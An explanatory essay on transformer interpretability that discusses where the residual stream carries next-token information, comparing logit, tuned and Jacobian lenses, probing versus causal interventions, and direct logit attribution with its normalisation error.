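# Where a transformer's residual stream carries the information behind its next token

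## The residual stream and what it means for it to carry information

The transformer is the neural network design behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. It takes a text and scores every token in a fixed vocabulary by how likely that token is to come next. A token can be a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Software picks a token with a high score, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A chatbot produces its whole answer by repeating these steps, one token at a time.

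Between the input text and the next-token scores, the model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token position. A stack of layers adds to these vectors, one layer after another. The running total at a position is that position's residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the field its usual picture of the stream as a channel that carries each layer's results to later layers and does no processing of its own.

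If a model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", something in its residual stream vectors made the score for "Paris" high. Researchers want to know at which position and after which layer the stream held this information, which part of the network put it there, and whether it was in a single place at all. These questions are hard to state clearly, partly because "carry" can mean several things and partly because the architecture alone determines some of the answers.

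### From tokens to scores

The model first looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, which holds one vector per vocabulary item. That vector starts the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer then has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write a layer of a standard modern model in the following way, where h(l) is the stream as it enters layer l:

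```
a(l)   = Attention( Norm( h(l) ) )
m(l)   = MLP( Norm( h(l) + a(l) ) )
h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)
```

Norm stands for normalisation, a rescaling that keeps the inputs to each part at a steady size. The common variant, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Only the copy that goes into attention or the MLP is normalised. The stream itself is not rescaled, and the third line is plain addition.

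Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head turns the vector at each position into three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. To update position p, the head compares the query at p with the keys at p and every earlier position, and converts the matches into weights that sum to one. It then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix, and adds it to the stream at p. Elhage and colleagues point out that the queries and keys determine which positions information comes from, while the value and output matrices separately determine what information is moved.

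The MLP multiplies a vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The units in the middle are its neurons. It treats each position by itself, so attention is the only place where anything crosses from one position to another, a point that *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates with parallel rivers, one per token. After the last layer, L, comes the step that produces the scores, or logits:

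```
logits = Unembedding × Norm( h(L) at the last position )
```

The unembedding matrix holds one vector per vocabulary item, and an item's logit measures how well the final residual vector lines up with that item's vector. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

Since every layer only adds to the residual stream, the final vector at a position equals the token's embedding plus everything that the heads and MLPs added there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write out this sum in full in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. The search for a location looks feasible because the logits are very nearly a sum of separate contributions. The final normalisation keeps the sum from being exact.

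Elhage and colleagues also conclude from the additive structure that the stream works as a kind of memory, since information that a component adds stays there until a later component removes it, and that components have to share this memory. A typical MLP has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons that have had the chance to write to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1. The individual entries of the vector have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that act on it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The natural unit of content in a residual vector is therefore a direction, so a direction is another place where information might sit.

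### How many vectors there are, and which one counts

A model can apply the unembedding at every position, and *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes one that does. In training, each position then supplies a prediction to learn from. When the model generates text, only the logits at the last position matter, because the others predict tokens that the text already contains. The last position is also the only one that can attend to the entire text.

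Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a residual vector of 4,096 numbers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each position therefore has 33 residual vectors, the embedding and the outputs of the 32 layers. If "The capital of France is" takes five tokens, the model processes six positions, including the marker that opens every text. That makes 198 vectors, or 811,008 numbers. To predict the next token, the model unembeds only one of these vectors, the final layer's output at the last position. That vector is the sum of the last token's embedding and the outputs of 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs, all at the last position.

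The word "France" is at the fifth of the six positions. MLPs can't move information between positions, so information from "France" can reach the last position only if an attention head adds it to the vector there. The equations don't determine which layer this happens in. It could be a head in layer 2 or layer 31, or several heads at different depths. Attention in each layer takes as input the stream entering that layer, so nothing takes the final vectors at the five earlier positions as input. Those five vectors can't affect this prediction, but the other 193 all can.

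Once the model has produced "Paris", the last position moves one step to the right. The model computes 33 new vectors there and leaves the old ones as they are, because no earlier position can depend on a later one. To save work, it stores the keys and values of the old positions in a cache, and the heads at the new position use those. A cache might look like a second place for information to hide. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, show why it is not one. The keys and values of a layer are fixed functions of the residual vector entering that layer:

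```
key(l, p)   = Rotation(p) × W_K × Norm( h(l, p) )
value(l, p) = W_V × Norm( h(l, p) )
```

where the rotation encodes the position number and the two matrices W do not change after training. Whatever is in the cache was in the stream first. The reverse fails. In Llama-3-8B the cache holds eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers each per layer and position, 2,048 numbers made from 4,096. Part of what a residual vector contains at a given layer is thus out of reach for any later position at that layer.

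Qasim and colleagues also show mathematically that the residual vectors of all positions at any one layer completely determine the next-token probabilities. When they moved entire sets of vectors between runs on different tasks, the output at every layer tested this way exactly matched that of the run the vectors came from, as the equations require. The statement "layer 15 contains what the model needs to answer" is therefore true for every prompt, and it is also true of layers 3 and 28. A claim about location is informative only if it concerns less than a full layer of vectors, such as one position, one head or one direction.

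In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) tested whether trained models leave usable copies of information at later positions, using five open models and a cache that kept only the newest 512 positions. Each prompt stated a secret code, continued with filler and then asked the model to choose the code from four candidates, so chance was 25%. They set the length of the filler so that the code's keys and values had just dropped out of the cache when the model processed the last token. Llama 3.1 8B still chose correctly in 82% of trials, Mistral 7B in 97% and the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer in all of them, while the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, was correct in 32%. With a longer definition of the code, and with the code ten positions past the edge of the window, Mistral still scored 89%, but Llama fell to 56% and both Qwen models were near chance.

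The only available explanation is that some token near the end of the window attended to the code while it was still in reach and copied it, and the last token then attended to that token. But because the experiment removes the original code, it shows only that the copy works when the original is gone. The model may not rely on the copy in an ordinary run, when a head can attend to the original directly.

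### Decodable, used, used nowhere else

The statement that the stream at "France" carries the name of the capital can mean three things. The weakest is that the name is decodable, meaning that some readout can recover it from the vector. The readout is usually a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, or a lens, which turns an intermediate vector into scores over the vocabulary. A stronger claim is that the model uses the name, so removing it from the vector changes the prediction. The strongest, which writers often mean without saying so, is that the model gets the name only from the stream at that position. Each claim needs its own evidence.

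Information is easy to decode from the residual stream. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), researchers asked models questions about images and then trained probes on the residual stream. The probes recovered what the question was about and also details that no question had covered. This is unsurprising, because the residual stream has thousands of dimensions and information stays in it until a component removes it.

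Information can be decodable without being used, even in a model small enough to inspect completely. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer to close nested brackets with the right type. Probes could decode how deeply nested the current position was and how far apart two brackets lay in the nesting structure, but deleting the directions the probes had found hardly changed accuracy. On the harder test sets, blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy on brackets at least ten positions apart by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014.

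The model may still use depth and distance. Further interventions by Sharma and colleagues, on the queries and keys, indicate that these directions help determine where the second layer's head attends. I would therefore apply "decodable but unused" only to the particular cut they made in the stream.

The same problem occurs in larger models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks down a probe for true and false statements into features, which are directions that a separate network had learned to pick out of the activations. Deleting the features closest to the probe's direction seldom changed the model's answers. Selecting features by how active they were as well flipped the behaviour nearly three times as often, but still in only 17.6% of cases. A probe's direction is therefore rather weak evidence of where to intervene.

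A successful intervention on one part of the stream does not show that the model carries the information nowhere else. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers have found a direction in the stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may also represent refusal in other directions, layers and components that nobody has looked for.

### Direct and total effect

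Saying that the model "uses" information is ambiguous, because a component can affect the logits in two ways. A head's direct effect comes from what it writes at the last position, which stays in the sum and reaches the unembedding unchanged. Its indirect effect comes through later heads and MLPs, which read the head's output and change what they write in response. Its total effect is the whole change in the model's output when someone alters the head and lets everything after it respond.

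*Successor Heads* (2023) describes how to measure a head's direct and total effects. To measure the direct effect, one runs the model normally, then subtracts the head's output from the final vector and adds a replacement. To measure the total effect, one makes the same replacement at the head and lets the remaining layers run on the altered stream.

A head's direct and total effects can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose the logit for "Paris" is 18 and a head contributes 2 of it directly. Zeroing the head's output only in the final residual stream lowers the logit to 16, a direct effect of 2. If the output is instead zeroed where the head writes it, the change also affects later layers. A later head might then contribute 1.5 more than before, so the logit falls only to 17.5, a total effect of 0.5. Another head might have a direct effect near zero but a large total effect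 because its output determines where a later head attends.

Real models behave like this. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) computed the direct and total effects of every layer in a 7-billion-parameter model on factual prompts. The two measures disagreed in most layers, and for most prompts the direct effect was larger, because later layers compensated for the loss. Without compensation, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer also damages whatever depends on it. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) has a similar comparison for the 45 components with the greatest direct effect on a multiple-choice task. The top two had a much lower total effect than their direct effect suggested, and one attention head in layer 24 had a far higher total effect than its neighbours did.

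A simpler reason to keep the two apart is that a component's output at any earlier position has a direct effect of exactly zero, since the model unembeds only the last position to predict the next token. Whatever the model computes at "France" can affect that prediction only through later attention heads. A method that measures only direct effects will therefore attribute the prediction entirely to the last position in any transformer.

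### One place or several

Papers that "localise" a function rarely spell out what would make the location unique. The following working definition is not taken from any of them. A component is the single locus of a behaviour if three things hold:

- Altering this component alone removes the behaviour.
- Keeping it alone suffices: corrupt the relevant information everywhere else, leave this component's output as it was, let later layers respond, and the behaviour survives.
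- No other component does the same job.

The last condition is necessary because a model can relay information through several steps. Suppose an MLP at "France" retrieves the capital, a head moves it to the last position, and a late MLP there raises the logit for "Paris". Breaking any of the three steps breaks the answer, and restoring any of them restores it, so researchers who ran both tests on different steps could each conclude that they had found the place.

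A behaviour can fail to have a single locus in three ways, and they leave different traces:

| Arrangement | Alter one component | Keep only that component intact | Others that do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single locus | Behaviour disappears | Behaviour survives | None |
| Many small additive contributions | Slight loss | Behaviour fails | Many, each as weak |
| Redundant copies | Little or no change | Behaviour survives | Every other copy |
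| Relay of successive steps | Behaviour disappears | Behaviour survives | Every other step |

Sharma and colleagues' bracket models nearly fit the first row. Blocking one link of the second layer's only head destroys performance. In the reverse test, they ran the model on a corrupted input and restored the correct residual vector at the closing bracket. Restoring it just before that head acted recovered nothing, while doing so just after recovered everything. But the model has only two heads, which leaves few alternatives, and Sharma and colleagues note that a task with one decisive token to retrieve may favour such a clean result. They repeated the experiment with subject-verb agreement in simple sentences, and blocking the corresponding link reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, the model had apparently learned a different solution, despite having the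 same architecture and task.

The later layers of large models are the obvious candidates for the small additive contributions. Csordás and colleagues found that each layer's contribution, relative to the size of the stream it adds to, drops sharply around the middle of Llama 3.1 70B and stays low until the final few layers. They interpret the second half of the network as making a long series of small adjustments to the current prediction. DeLise and Cromelin's secret codes persisted after their own cache entries were gone, which shows that a relay can leave redundant copies behind, so one behaviour can belong to two rows of the table at once.

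Each of these arrangements can extend across layers, positions or directions in the stream. Small contributions can come from thirty heads in one layer or from one head in each of thirty layers. Copies can sit at neighbouring positions or in two directions of the same vector. A relay can pass through the layers at one position or move between positions as it does so. Which arrangement a function appears to have also depends on the size of the unit examined. Layer 20 of Llama-3-8B contains 32 heads and 14,336 neurons, so a function located in that one layer may not be located in any single neuron.

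## Reading a prediction from each layer

A residual vector has the same number of dimensions at every layer, so a researcher can take the vector at layer 10, skip the remaining layers, and apply the final normalisation and the unembedding. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, as if the model had ended at layer 10. Repeating it at every layer gives a series of rankings for one position. These rankings show where the model's eventual next token first comes top, but that layer isn't necessarily the one that determines the prediction.

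This is the simplest kind of lens. Two others change the vector before the unembedding, and the three can show the answer at very different layers for the same prompt.

### Three lenses and what they assume

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It leaves the vector as it is:

```
logit lens(l) = softmax( Unembedding × Norm( h(l) ) )
```

The logit lens assumes that all layers use the coordinates of the last one, so that the direction that raises the score of "Paris" at the end also stands for Paris at layer 10. This is nearly right close to the output, where few layers remain to change anything, but it fails in early layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that the top tokens of early logit-lens readouts come mostly from outside the thousand most frequent ones. Those rarer tokens make up nearly all of the vocabulary,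 so this is roughly what a meaningless ranking would produce. (Researchers also apply the same projection to the output of a single head or MLP, which measures its direct effect.)

In 2023 Belrose and colleagues added a correction for each layer, a matrix A and a constant vector b, and called the result the tuned lens:

```
tuned lens(l) = softmax( Unembedding × Norm( A(l) × h(l) + b(l) ) )
```

Training keeps the model's own weights fixed and adjusts only A and b to minimize the KL divergence between the readout's probabilities and the full model's. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The tuned lens will use anything in the vector that correlates with the final output, whether or not the later layers use it. When the vector contains little useful information, b can still supply an average prediction.

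The newest of the three comes from Anthropic, the company behind Claude. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced the trained matrix with one that they calculate from the model itself, the Jacobian lens:

```
J(l) = average of  ∂h(L, q) / ∂h(l, p)   over prompts, positions p, and positions q ≥ p

Jacobian lens(l) = softmax( Unembedding × Norm( J(l) × h(l) ) )
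```

The expression being averaged is a Jacobian, a table of slopes. Its entry in row i and column j measures how much number i of the final vector at position q changes per unit of a small change in number j of the layer-l vector at position p. Gurnee and colleagues average these tables over a thousand texts of 128 tokens each. Since q can be any later position, the average includes a vector's effects, through attention, on words the model will write later. Averaging largely cancels effects specific to one text and leaves a direction's general tendency to make the model produce a certain word, now or later.

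The Jacobian lens treats the rest of the network as linear and misses context-specific uses of a direction. It can only identify concepts that have a single-token name, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Setting J to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

To see what the correction does, suppose a model's stream has only two numbers. The unembedding scores "red" by the first number and "Mars" by the second, but the middle layers store Mars in the first number and a later layer moves it to the second. For a middle vector of (3, 0), the logit lens gives "red" a score of 3 and "Mars" a score of 0. Slightly increasing the first number at that layer increases the second number of the final vector. J applies the same change, turning (3, 0) into (0, 3), so "Mars" gets the higher score.

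Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on a real prompt for which Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to reach the answer "red" by way of Mars. They give depth as a percentage of the model's layers:

| Lens | Top-ranked tokens, from early to late layers |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | Word fragments up to about 58%, then "Mars", then "red" |
| Tuned lens | "red" from 38% onwards |
| Jacobian lens | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

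The answer appears in the tuned lens readout at 38% of the model's depth, where the Jacobian lens readout still shows the model working out that the question is about a colour. Gurnee and colleagues' explanation is that a tuned lens can detect early what kind of token is coming and then rank the most likely token of that kind first. Its top token can therefore be correct before the model has worked out the answer.

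When the comparison was repeated on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step, the Jacobian lens recovered that step most often in every set. The tuned lens recovered it least often, and almost never in the two sets where the next token was only a full stop or a line break. However, the tuned lens was the best at predicting the next token at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was the worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. A claim that the answer "appears at layer 20" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the lens.

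### When the next token becomes readable

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained tuned lenses for eight open models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They counted how often each layer's readout ranked the final token first. In two 32-billion-parameter models, with vocabularies of around 100,000 tokens, the tuned lens did so at about 20% of positions at layer 1. Elsewhere the paper gives 28 to 33% for layer 1 and doesn't explain the difference. In the middle layers, the tuned lens rose to about 56%. The logit lens ranked the final token first at only about 1% of positions in the early layers and 3 to 10% in the middle ones, and it reached 30 to 50% only in the last fifth or so of the network.

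A fifth of all tokens are readable at layer 1, but Gupta and colleagues found evidence that most of these are easy to predict. They cut Wikipedia passages at random points, gave them to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, and followed the tuned lens's top token through the layers. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most frequent in the corpus, which are mainly punctuation and words like "the". Only a third of the model's final predictions were among those ten.

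Almost 80% of these frequent first-layer candidates lost the top rank by the last layer. Rarer first-layer candidates, from outside the thousand most frequent tokens, lost it nearly every time. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". About one early guess in five survives, close to the 20% that Lombardo and colleagues found in other models, so many of the early hits Lombardo and colleagues found are probably places where a very common token happened to be right.

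It is less clear whether the guesses come from the model or from the lens. A lens trained to match the output will predict common words when the vector contains little information about that output, so frequent tokens at the top may only mean that layer 1 has little information. Gupta and colleagues tested for bias by retraining a lens after reducing the influence of "the" on the training a thousandfold. "The" was still the second most common top token in early layers. The word's frequency in the lens's training data is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the test doesn't show that any later layer uses the guess.

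Evidence from Gurnee and colleagues suggests that the lens is responsible. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, nearly all the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from b, which is the same for every input. They conclude that the tuned lens ignores its input there. That can't be quite true of Lombardo and colleagues' models, because a lens that ignored its input would predict the same token everywhere, and "the" makes up only 4 to 5% of text by Gupta and colleagues' count, far short of 20%. The lens must be using something in the vector, most likely the current token, which dominates the stream at layer 1. For example, "the" often follows "in".

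The same problem affects one of the better-known results about depth. Gupta and colleagues found that when the model's prediction is a determiner such as "the", it first reaches the top rank at around layer 5 in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B. Nouns, verbs and adjectives first reach it closer to layer 20. But if a readout ranks "the" first by default, "the" will seem to be predicted early whenever it is the model's final prediction. Gupta and colleagues also recorded the last layer at which a token reached the top rank and found the same order. This does not remove the problem, because a default that matches the final prediction stays at the top rank.

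Their results on facts are harder to dismiss, because names are not default guesses. They gave the models prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", whose answer takes several tokens, and kept the cases that the model got right. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token became the top prediction at around layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Once the model has written "New York", "City" is easy to predict. The depth at which a token becomes readable therefore varies with how predictable the token is, even within one answer, and this model does not form all its predictions at a single layer.

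Gupta and colleagues also checked one of their readings without a lens. On multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens showed the letters A to D all rising to the top ranks in the first half of the network, then swapping ranks in the second half. To test this, they took the vector at the generation position from a prompt about whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when the vector was inserted in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was inserted in later ones. The layer where the answers switched matched the lens's estimate in three of the four models, but not in Llama3-8B, where "neutral" stayed among the top tokens although it was not an option.

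### Three phases of depth

Lombardo and colleagues used their lenses for a different purpose as well, to find out which directions of the stream hold the predictive information and how those directions change with depth. They write the lens's matrix A as the identity plus a correction. A singular value decomposition of the correction lists the directions of the stream on which it acts most strongly. They keep the top k directions, mainly between 5 and 15% of the total, and compare each layer's set with the next layer's:

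```
similarity(l) = (1/k) × ( cos θ1 + cos θ2 + ... + cos θk )
```

The angles θ are the principal angles between the two sets. The similarity is 1 if the two sets span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular.

In all eight models the similarity rose, stayed roughly level, and fell. Lombardo and colleagues divide the network into three phases at the two points where the trend changes. On average the first phase covers 19.8% of the depth, the second 59.0% and the third 21.2%. They think the early layers add many candidate tokens in overlapping directions, and the middle layers then raise one candidate above the others. The last layers write that candidate into the direction that the unembedding scores, with updates up to ten times as large as earlier ones. Deeper models have a longer middle phase, while the first and last phases take up a nearly constant number of layers.

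The division into three comes partly from the method, which looks for exactly one bend in each half of the network. The lens's accuracy climbs smoothly through both bends.

A bigger concern is that the comparison leaves out b and ignores the size of the correction. Gurnee and colleagues found that in Sonnet 4.5's early layers, the tuned lens's matrix is almost exactly the identity, so nearly all of the lens's effect comes from b. If the same holds for Qwen2.5 and OLMo2, the first phase describes the directions of the matrix's correction where that correction hardly matters. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they ran no interventions.

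The Jacobian lens also suggests three stretches of layers, but with different boundaries. In Sonnet 4.5, its readouts are mostly noise for the first third of the depth. From about 38% to 92% of the depth, they are words for concepts related to the task, and in the last few layers they switch to the next token. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know whether the early layers lack such content or their lens fails to read it.

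### Content that the next token does not need

The residual stream vector at the generation position also contains information that has nothing to do with the next token. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while internally computing 3² − 2. They applied the Jacobian lens at the token "ook" in "crookedly", where the model only has to continue the word with the next token, "edly".

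From early to late layers, the top readouts were "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", which is 3², and then "seven", the result. "Answer" and "equals" appeared beside it. In the final layers, the readout switched to "edly". Neither the copied sentence nor the model's output contained any numbers.

Over many trials of this kind, with sums and with things to think about such as citrus fruits, the target almost never appeared in the readout unless the prompt mentioned it. It appeared most often when the prompt said to think about it, less often when the prompt said to ignore it, and least often when there was no instruction. The next token is the same in each case, so the generation position holds a result that the next token doesn't require. The lens can pick up such a result because it also averages over later outputs.

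It would be easy to conclude that the last layers erase "seven" to make room for "edly". A readout shows only what ranks highest, however, and a concept can lose its rank while remaining in the vector. *What do your logits know?*, the study of image questions mentioned earlier, has evidence on how much survives to the very end. Each image showed three to ten simple objects, and the model had to say in one word whether a particular one was there. Besides the residual stream, the researchers probed the tuned lens's scores across layers and the highest final logits. For Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the three models they tested, the results were:

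| What the probe received | Colour of the object asked about (accuracy; chance 0.12) | Number of other objects (average error; baseline 2.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, best layer | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Tuned-lens scores of the top two answers, all layers | 0.62 | 1.13 |
| Top 2 final logits | 0.14 | 1.78 |
| As many final logits as the model has layers | 0.84 | 1.51 |
| Fifteen times as many | 0.85 | 0.84 |

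The two highest logits, in practice those for "yes" and "no", retain almost no information about the colour, but a few dozen logits are enough to recover it almost completely. The question sometimes mentioned the colour, but even from the final logits the probes also recovered features of the object that the question hadn't mentioned. Recovery of the number of other objects, which no question asked about, improves more gradually as logits are added. The paper describes image noise as predictable "with high accuracy" from the top two logits, but in its table, where chance for the type of noise is 0.33, the accuracy is only 0.37 in Qwen3-VL-8B and about 0.5 in the other two models.

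The unembedding discards almost none of the information in the normalised final vector. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual vector has numbers, so the complete list of logits normally determines that vector. The loss happens afterwards, when software keeps only the highest scores or a single token.

### Which part of the vector changes the output

That a lens can read "seven" does not show that the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues tested for use by editing the stream along the lens's own directions. Each token has a lens vector, a row of Unembedding × J(l), which is the direction that the lens associates with that token. To exchange one concept for another, they measure how much of each lens vector the stream contains, swap the two amounts, and leave everything else alone:

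```
V     = [ v_spider , v_ant ]
c     = pseudoinverse(V) × h
h_new = h + V × ( swap(c) − c )
```

For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model normally answers "8". After the swap from spider to ant, it answered "6". On 50 prompts with a similar unstated middle step, the swap made the new concept's answer the top prediction in 70% of cases for both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

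Swapping the vector for the middle step, "spider", took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the vectors for the answers. This suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has the number, and that the swap doesn't change the answer directly through some "8" contained in the "spider" vector.

Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of a concept lies along these directions, starting from vectors made without the lens. For each concept, they recorded the stream just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" that concept, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into the best approximation using only 16 lens vectors with positive weights, and a remainder. The approximation accounted for just 6 to 7% of the vector's variance.

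In the test, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the item with another that had not been among the model's ten likeliest answers, and counted how often the replacement reached the top five:

| Direction of the swap | Replacement among the top five answers |
|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | 88% |
| Part made of 16 lens vectors | 59% |
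| Remainder | 5% |

Also holding the relevant lens directions at their original values reduced the effect of the remainder to zero. The small part of the vector therefore affects the model's output far more than its share of the variance suggests.

Two things weaken this result. Gurnee and colleagues defined lens vectors by their average effect on the output, so we would expect these vectors to affect the output more than other directions do. They also rescaled all the changes to the same size. A part with 6 to 7% of the variance has about a quarter of the whole vector's length, so the rescaling enlarged it nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The experiment compares how strongly equal amounts of each part affect the answer, but does not measure how much each part contributes at its natural size.

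The prompts with a middle step are a fairer test because the swapped concept is not the word the model is about to output. On 90 such prompts, swapping the part along the lens vectors changed the top answer as intended in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When the lens directions were held fixed, swapping the remainder worked in only 6%. So the remainder has some effect, mostly through the lens directions at later layers.

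Gurnee and colleagues made these swaps at every token position and over a range of layers. A successful swap therefore shows that the model uses the direction somewhere in that range, but not which position or layer the next token depends on.

### Readable but unused, used but unreadable

A lens can show information the model doesn't use and miss information it does use. Gurnee and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage that never named its language. The word "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens about equally often whatever the task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or an author who wrote in it. For the author, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo.

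The same swap made no difference when the model only had to continue the passage, which it did in fluent Spanish. The model still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. These results held across eight passages. The readout was the same in every task, so only the intervention showed which tasks depended on it.

In the second example, the lens misses information that the model is using. Given text with lines of even length, the model breaks its own lines at about the right column, so it must keep some count of characters. No numbers appeared in the Jacobian lens while it did this, and swapping the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions in the prompt, and the model answered "46". The same swap changed the answer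 to "65". Across eleven passages, the line breaks depended on a count that the lens did not show. If a concept doesn't appear in a readout, that is therefore weak evidence that it is absent from the stream.

The Jacobian lens has had little testing outside Anthropic's own models, and some of the results are unfavourable. In an informal independent test on GPT-2 small, it ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. On GPT-2 medium, it did worse at 22 of 23 layers. The test used 30 texts, and later 150, whereas Gurnee and colleagues used a thousand. The smaller number of texts probably doesn't explain the result, because Gurnee and colleagues found that ten were enough for their lens to beat the others on Sonnet 4.5. Leaving the first positions of each text out of the average improved the early-layer ranks about twentyfold, but the Jacobian lens still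 did worse than the logit lens.

The Jacobian lens's defeat at next-token prediction is no surprise, since it also came last on that measure in Sonnet 4.5. Its worse results in GPT-2 on the tokens one to five positions further ahead are more troubling, because its average includes later outputs precisely to capture such effects. However, the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so it is a hard baseline to beat there. The test also did not cover unspoken middle steps like "Mars" or "spider", the task on which the Jacobian lens did best in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues studied almost only large models and do not know whether small ones hold the same kind of content in their middle layers.

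## Dividing the final logits among heads and layers

A lens shows what the residual vector at some layer would predict, but not which heads and MLPs produced that prediction. Direct logit attribution takes a logit computed from the final vector and divides it among the components that wrote to the last position, using values from a single run of the model.

### Each component's share

In the sum that makes up the final vector, write c0 for the embedding of the last token and c1 to cn for the outputs of all the heads and MLPs at that position:

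```
h(L)     = c0 + c1 + ... + cn
s        = root mean square of h(L)
logit(t) = u(t) · h(L) / s
         = u(t) · c0 / s  +  u(t) · c1 / s  +  ...  +  u(t) · cn / s
```

Here u(t) is the unembedding vector of token t, with the learned constants of the normalisation multiplied in. Each term in the last line is one component's share of the logit. The shares add up exactly because s is fixed at its value from the finished run. A share only approximates how much the logit would drop without that component, since removing the component would also change s.

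Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If a component adds 3 to every logit, it may account for a large share of the logit for "Paris", but it leaves every probability unchanged. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) therefore measures each contribution relative to the average over the vocabulary. The other common solution is to divide up a logit difference, replacing u(t) with u(answer) − u(rival).

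What a logit difference measures depends on the token chosen for comparison. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) discusses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The difference between the "Mary" and "John" logits shows what raises one name's logit above the other's. Anything that promotes names in general raises both logits and cancels out.

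For a worked example, suppose three components write towards the answer and away from its rival by 2.0, 1.5 and −0.5, and the scale is 2:

| Component | Amount written | Share of the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Total | 3.0 | 1.5 |

According to the attribution, removing A should leave a logit difference of 0.5. But the final vector is shorter without A. If the scale falls to 1.25, the remaining 1.0 becomes 1.0 / 1.25 = 0.8, so removing A lowers the logit difference by 0.7 rather than 1.0. The error of 0.3 is the amount B and C wrote times the change in 1/s. It depends on the other components' output and on the length of the vector, so a component's share doesn't indicate how large its error is.

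### How large the normalisation error is

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They compared each head's share with its direct effect on the correct token's logit, which they measured by removing the head's output and recomputing the scale. Over 1,000 texts of 512 tokens each, the average gap was 49% of the average direct effect (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%).

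They also made a version of the model without the problem. During a short period of further training, they replaced division by each vector's own spread with division by a fixed average, one normalisation at a time. The error in this version was zero, as it must be when the scale can't change. A control model that had the same amount of training but kept its LayerNorm had an error of 58%.

The 49% doesn't apply directly to logit differences, because Baroni and colleagues used the logit of a single token. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, points out that when removing a component shortens the final vector, part of the change is common to all logits and cancels in a difference. In his removal tests on GPT-2, the ratio of actual to predicted effect was negative when he measured it in raw logits. The 49% is also an average over all heads, and the error for the few heads with the largest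 shares could be quite different.

Holding the scale fixed also hides components that work by changing it. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues examined three neurons in the last MLP that shift all logits by about the same amount, so they contribute almost nothing to any logit difference. Replacing their activations with the average still made the model's predictions worse, but it made no difference in the version without LayerNorm. The neurons had therefore affected the predictions only through the scale. Direct logit attribution would rank them near the bottom, although they seem to regulate the model's confidence.

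### Which position a head read from

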